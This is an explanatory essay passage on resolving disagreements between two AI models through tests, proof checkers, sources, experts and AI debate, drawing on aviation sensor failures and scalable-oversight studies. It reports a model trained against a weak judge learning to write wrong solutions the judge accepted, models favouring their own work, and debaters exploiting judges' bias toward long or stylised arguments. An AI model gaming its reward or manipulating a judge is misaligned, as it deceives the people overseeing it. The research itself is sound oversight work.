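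The problem began on the ground, when workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly covering the sensors, according to Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report. Water got into at least two of the sensors and froze during the flight without the crew knowing.

About an hour into the flight, the pilots slowed down to test the system that automatically keeps the aircraft from stalling. They waited for it to activate, but it never did. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the protection didn't work because two sensors were frozen at an angle that looked normal for cruising. The third sensor still worked and set off the stall warning. The pilots lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board.

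The investigators also blamed the pilots' lack of training for such flights and the low altitude at which they ran the test. But three sensors with a majority rule gave worse protection here than a system that reacts to any disagreement, because a majority rule treats the sensor that differs as the broken one. The comparison on the revised 737 MAX would have detected a frozen sensor if the other one had been working.

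This happened again on another Airbus, an A321 registered D-AIDP. According to the security company Pen Test Partners, two of the plane's sensors stuck in similar positions during the climb, and the computers discarded the correct reading from the third. This time the frozen value was too high, so the system pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The plane was high enough for the pilots to regain control.

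The aircraft's fault display then listed the third sensor as faulty, although it was the only one of the three that was working. On advice from technicians on the ground, the crew switched off the unit that processes that sensor's data. This changed nothing, and they switched it back on. The technicians suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen only after looking at the angle readings.

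## What can settle a disagreement without a third vote?

Navigators rarely had to rely on their clocks alone, though the chronometer rule assumes they did. Fisher observed the moon and discovered that his nine chronometers were fast. A user whose two models disagree can often get outside evidence too, by asking for an answer in a form that a program or a person can check.

An outside check is less likely than a third model to repeat the first two models' mistakes, because it isn't trained on the same data. It can also reject both answers, which a third model can't do if it only chooses between them.

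### Running the code

If two models write different programs for the same job, the user can run both on a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. If one program passes every test and the other fails some, the user should keep the first. If both fail any tests, neither is right.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because tests can miss a rare fault. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with AI programmers, the most common fault seems to have affected about 419 cases in a million. A program with that fault has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the user would need about 7,000 tests.

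Two programs make rare faults easier to find. The user can run both on a million random inputs, without knowing any of the correct outputs, and look for an input on which they differ. Then somebody has to work out the correct output for that one input. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, the input might have been three points and a circle, and a person can work out the correct output for those with a pencil and a ruler. This method can't find a fault that both programs share.

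The tests may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI models argue about whether programs were correct. The arguments revealed that some tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had tests that didn't match the instructions. A program that follows the instructions exactly can fail such tests. If one of the two models writes the tests, they may also be wrong, because a model that has misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in both its program and its tests.

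### Checking a proof

Mathematicians can apply a stricter test by writing a proof in a language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker then verifies that every step follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, regardless of how persuasive the proof sounds.

A vote among three recent papers on the invariant subspace problem would have favored the wrong answer two to one. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator on such a space is a linear map that stretches no distance by more than a fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Per Enflo and Charles Neville argued in separate papers posted in 2023 that the answer is yes. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample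 found by one of its Claude models, with a version of the proof in Lean.

In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof on a separate system and ran it through three different checkers, which all accepted it. That settles the disagreement without anyone having to find the mistakes in the 2023 papers first.

A checker confirms only the statement it is given, which may not be the one people care about. The auditors therefore traced every definition in the formal statement. They confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which Enflo and Charles Read had published counterexamples in the 1980s. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and the proof no longer passed. If it had still passed, something would have been wrong with the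 proof or the checker.

Checkers have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed that Lean accepted a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, but the invariant subspace proof used 4.34.1, which came after the fix. Anthropic also had two external programs check its own 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two checkers are enough because, if they disagree, mathematicians can treat the theorem as unproved until they know why, much as the revised 737 MAX switches MCAS off when its sensors disagree.

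A proof checker can settle a disagreement only if one of the models supplies a valid proof. If the checker rejects a proof, the claim may still be true, and another proof may work. Most questions people ask AI models can't be stated in a formal language.

Some mathematical answers are easy to check without a formal proof. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that a polynomial map can always be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that the map sends to the same output. If one model had called the conjecture true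 and another had produced this map, a user with algebra software could have settled the matter in minutes.

### Looking up a source

When models disagree about a fact, the user can ask each one for its source and read the sources. The people in Yi's transcription project did this by going back to the original page.

A program can settle part of a disagreement by checking quotations against their source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The models could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text. This exposes invented quotations. It doesn't show whether a passage supports the claim or whether the next sentence retracts it, so a model can defend a wrong answer using only genuine quotations.

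The source may also be wrong or out of date. If only one model relied on it, checking the source could lead the user to choose that model's wrong answer.

### Asking again and comparing confidence

If there is nothing to look up, the user can put the question to each model again in different words and see which one changes its answer. How well this works depends on why the models make mistakes. Suppose each of two models always gets 85% of yes-or-no questions right and always gets 5% wrong, however the user words them. On the remaining 10% its answer is a coin toss. Each model is then right 90% of the time on a single try. If the two are independent, they disagree on 180 questions out of 1,000, and the user asks both several more times:

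- On 90 of the 180, one model keeps its answer and the other wavers. The steady model is right on 85 of these.
- On the other 90, both models are steady or both waver, so asking again doesn't help and the user tosses a coin.

This raises the pair's accuracy from 90% to 94%, while a third model of the same quality would raise it to 97.2%. Kelly and colleagues found roughly this split between steady and wavering errors on easy questions. On hard questions, steadiness is a weaker sign that an answer is right, as Ding found with GPT-4.1.

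The user should start a new conversation each time and not mention the disagreement. A model that learns that another model disagrees may change a right answer, as models did in the conformity experiments.

Comparing how confident the models are takes less effort. To beat the better of two models, a user needs information about the particular question, and accurate confidence scores would provide it. Suppose each model is correctly 99% sure of its answer on half of the questions and 81% sure on the other half, so each is right 90% of the time overall. If the user sides with the more confident model and tosses a coin when they are equally confident, the pair is right 94.5% of the time.

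That calculation assumes the models are unsure about different questions. If they are unsure about the same ones, their confidence is always equal and the pair stays at 90%. Real confidence scores also mean different things for different models, as Gemini's and Claude's did in the Lenz study.

People's confidence is also somewhat useful. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read debates between AI models and chose the statement they thought was true. They were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident.

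### Asking an expert

An expert can settle questions that no test or source covers, such as whether a contract clause is enforceable. But experts are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes, particularly when a model's answer is long.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models how reliably a person can check a model's answer, using the probability that a round of checking passes a false claim and the probability that the person carries it out wrongly. If these are, for illustration, 50% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 60% of the time and five independent checks at most 8% of the time. But if a badly done check makes a true claim fail, 41% of true claims will fail at least one of the five, so extra checks are useful only if the person does them carefully.

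What the expert looks at also matters. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI models did freelance jobs, including a 3D design for a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An expert who compared only the pictures could have preferred the wrong design.

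The Center also built an AI judge that opened the files in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted this judge using results from earlier models, but still concluded that human judges were necessary.

### Letting the models argue

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. If that is true, a judge who couldn't answer the question alone may still be able to tell which side is right, so the judge doesn't have to be as good as a third model.

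Early results were encouraging. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters had the story and the judges didn't. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. For comparison, some judges heard only one adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time but had to take questions:

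| | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, while making the single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate.

These judges had a lot to gain from debate because they couldn't read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with AI models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

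In most of these experiments, the researchers told each debater which side to take, whereas in a real disagreement each model defends the answer it gave. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior views. A model told to defend a wrong answer therefore has a disadvantage it wouldn't have in a real disagreement, so experiments with assigned sides may make debate look better than it is.

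Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which one model chose which answer to defend. When that model argued alone, it convinced judges equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones slightly less often.

### When debate helps the judge

In a study by Elasky and colleagues, one copy of a model wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither copy was assigned a side. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids.

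The table compares debate with a version that had no critic. The gain is in points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of correct verdicts, the judge had checked the solution for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
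| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two results could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

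Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. The two judges that gained nothing often summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. Even a judge that is poor at the task can benefit, as Gemini 3 Flash did despite solving only 12.5% of the puzzles alone. Letting the two sides reply to each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged, so one objection was enough. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so a user who accepted the critic's verdict would have done about as well. The judge is therefore useful mainly as protection against a critic that might be misleading.

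### When debate misleads the judge

Carro and colleagues tested both people and AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. The AI judges in this table had no such view planted in their instructions, so their starting scores aren't comparable with people's:

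| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are too large to put down to chance. Debate improved people's judgment and a single adviser didn't, but people still chose the false statement 42% of the time after a debate. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, was moderately accurate before the debates and did no better than guessing after them.

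Several human judges did better than one. When groups voted after reading the debate, 62.5% of the groups chose the true statement. Discussion didn't improve accuracy. People who discussed the debate with others were 63.0% accurate beforehand and 62.2% accurate afterward.

A judge may also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate about a detective story, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side using jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to the facts that came first. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever suspect it accused. The researchers had kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI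 judges, so ordinary differences in style may matter less.

Only 30% of the participants could say which side the researchers had rewritten, and those who could were less likely to believe that side. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. A judge may therefore do better by looking for evidence that one side can't explain than by comparing the two performances.

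The order of speaking may also matter. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found instead that the model speaking second had an advantage. With an AI judge, the user can run the debate again with the order reversed, as Khan and colleagues did, and distrust a verdict that changes.

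### Bias in AI judges

Models tend to favour their own work, so asking one of the two models which answer is better is an unreliable way to settle a disagreement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, yet they preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model always chose its own answer, using it as the judge would give the same result as using that model alone.

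A judge unrelated to either model avoids this problem, but it may still have biases that a debater can exploit. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker judge accepted its solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

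Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. In early trials, though, the critic won almost every time because its objections kept getting longer and the judge favoured long ones. The researchers had to limit objections to 150 words. For the same reason, a user who asks an AI judge to compare two answers should keep them similar in length.

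### A pair with an arbiter or three models

When two models disagree, the user can call an arbiter or a third model. Either way, the answers on which the first two agree stay as they are. If *f* is the share of questions on which both models accept the same wrong answer, *d* is the share on which they disagree, and the arbiter is right on a share *q* of the disagreements, then on yes-or-no questions

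share wrong = *f* + *d*(1 − *q*)

A third model is just an arbiter with its own value of *q*. The table uses the three cases from the discussion of shared errors, in all of which each model is right 90% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Shared misconception | Easy and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent on | 18% | 9.5% | 13.5% |
| Wrong with a perfect arbiter | 1% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
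| Wrong with a third model | 2.8% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| How often the third model is right on disagreements | 90% | 95% | 71% |

An arbiter is better than a third model only if it is right more often on the disputed questions. These tend to be harder than average, so an arbiter's overall accuracy can be misleading. In the last column, the third model is right on 90% of all questions but only 71% of the disputed ones. An arbiter that was right on 90% of the disputed questions would reduce the share of all questions answered wrongly from 7.2% to 4.6%.

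A perfect arbiter helps most in that case. It prevents about 39 more errors per 1,000 questions than a third model would, and has to check 135 questions, or between three and four for each extra error prevented. It has to check ten questions per extra error prevented when errors are independent, and 19 with the shared misconception. If the arbiter is an expert who charges by the hour, a third model may be the better choice in the second column, where the third model settles nearly all the disagreements correctly.

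Judges of debates often fall short of this standard. If the models' errors are independent, a judge who was right on 88% of disagreements, like the people in Khan and colleagues' experiment, would leave 3.2% of all questions wrong. A judge who was right on 57.6%, like those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, would leave 8.6% wrong, barely better than the 10% from a coin toss. These figures are rough because those judges faced different questions from the ones imagined here.

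An arbiter called only when the models disagree cannot correct a false agreement. In the case of the shared misconception, even a perfect arbiter would miss the 53 questions per 1,000 on which both models give the same wrong answer. Tests and proof checkers often take so little computation that the user can run them on every answer, whether or not the models agree. If the arbiter is a person, the user can also send them a random sample of the agreed answers. A sample of 50 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 53 errors, but most of the others would go unchecked.
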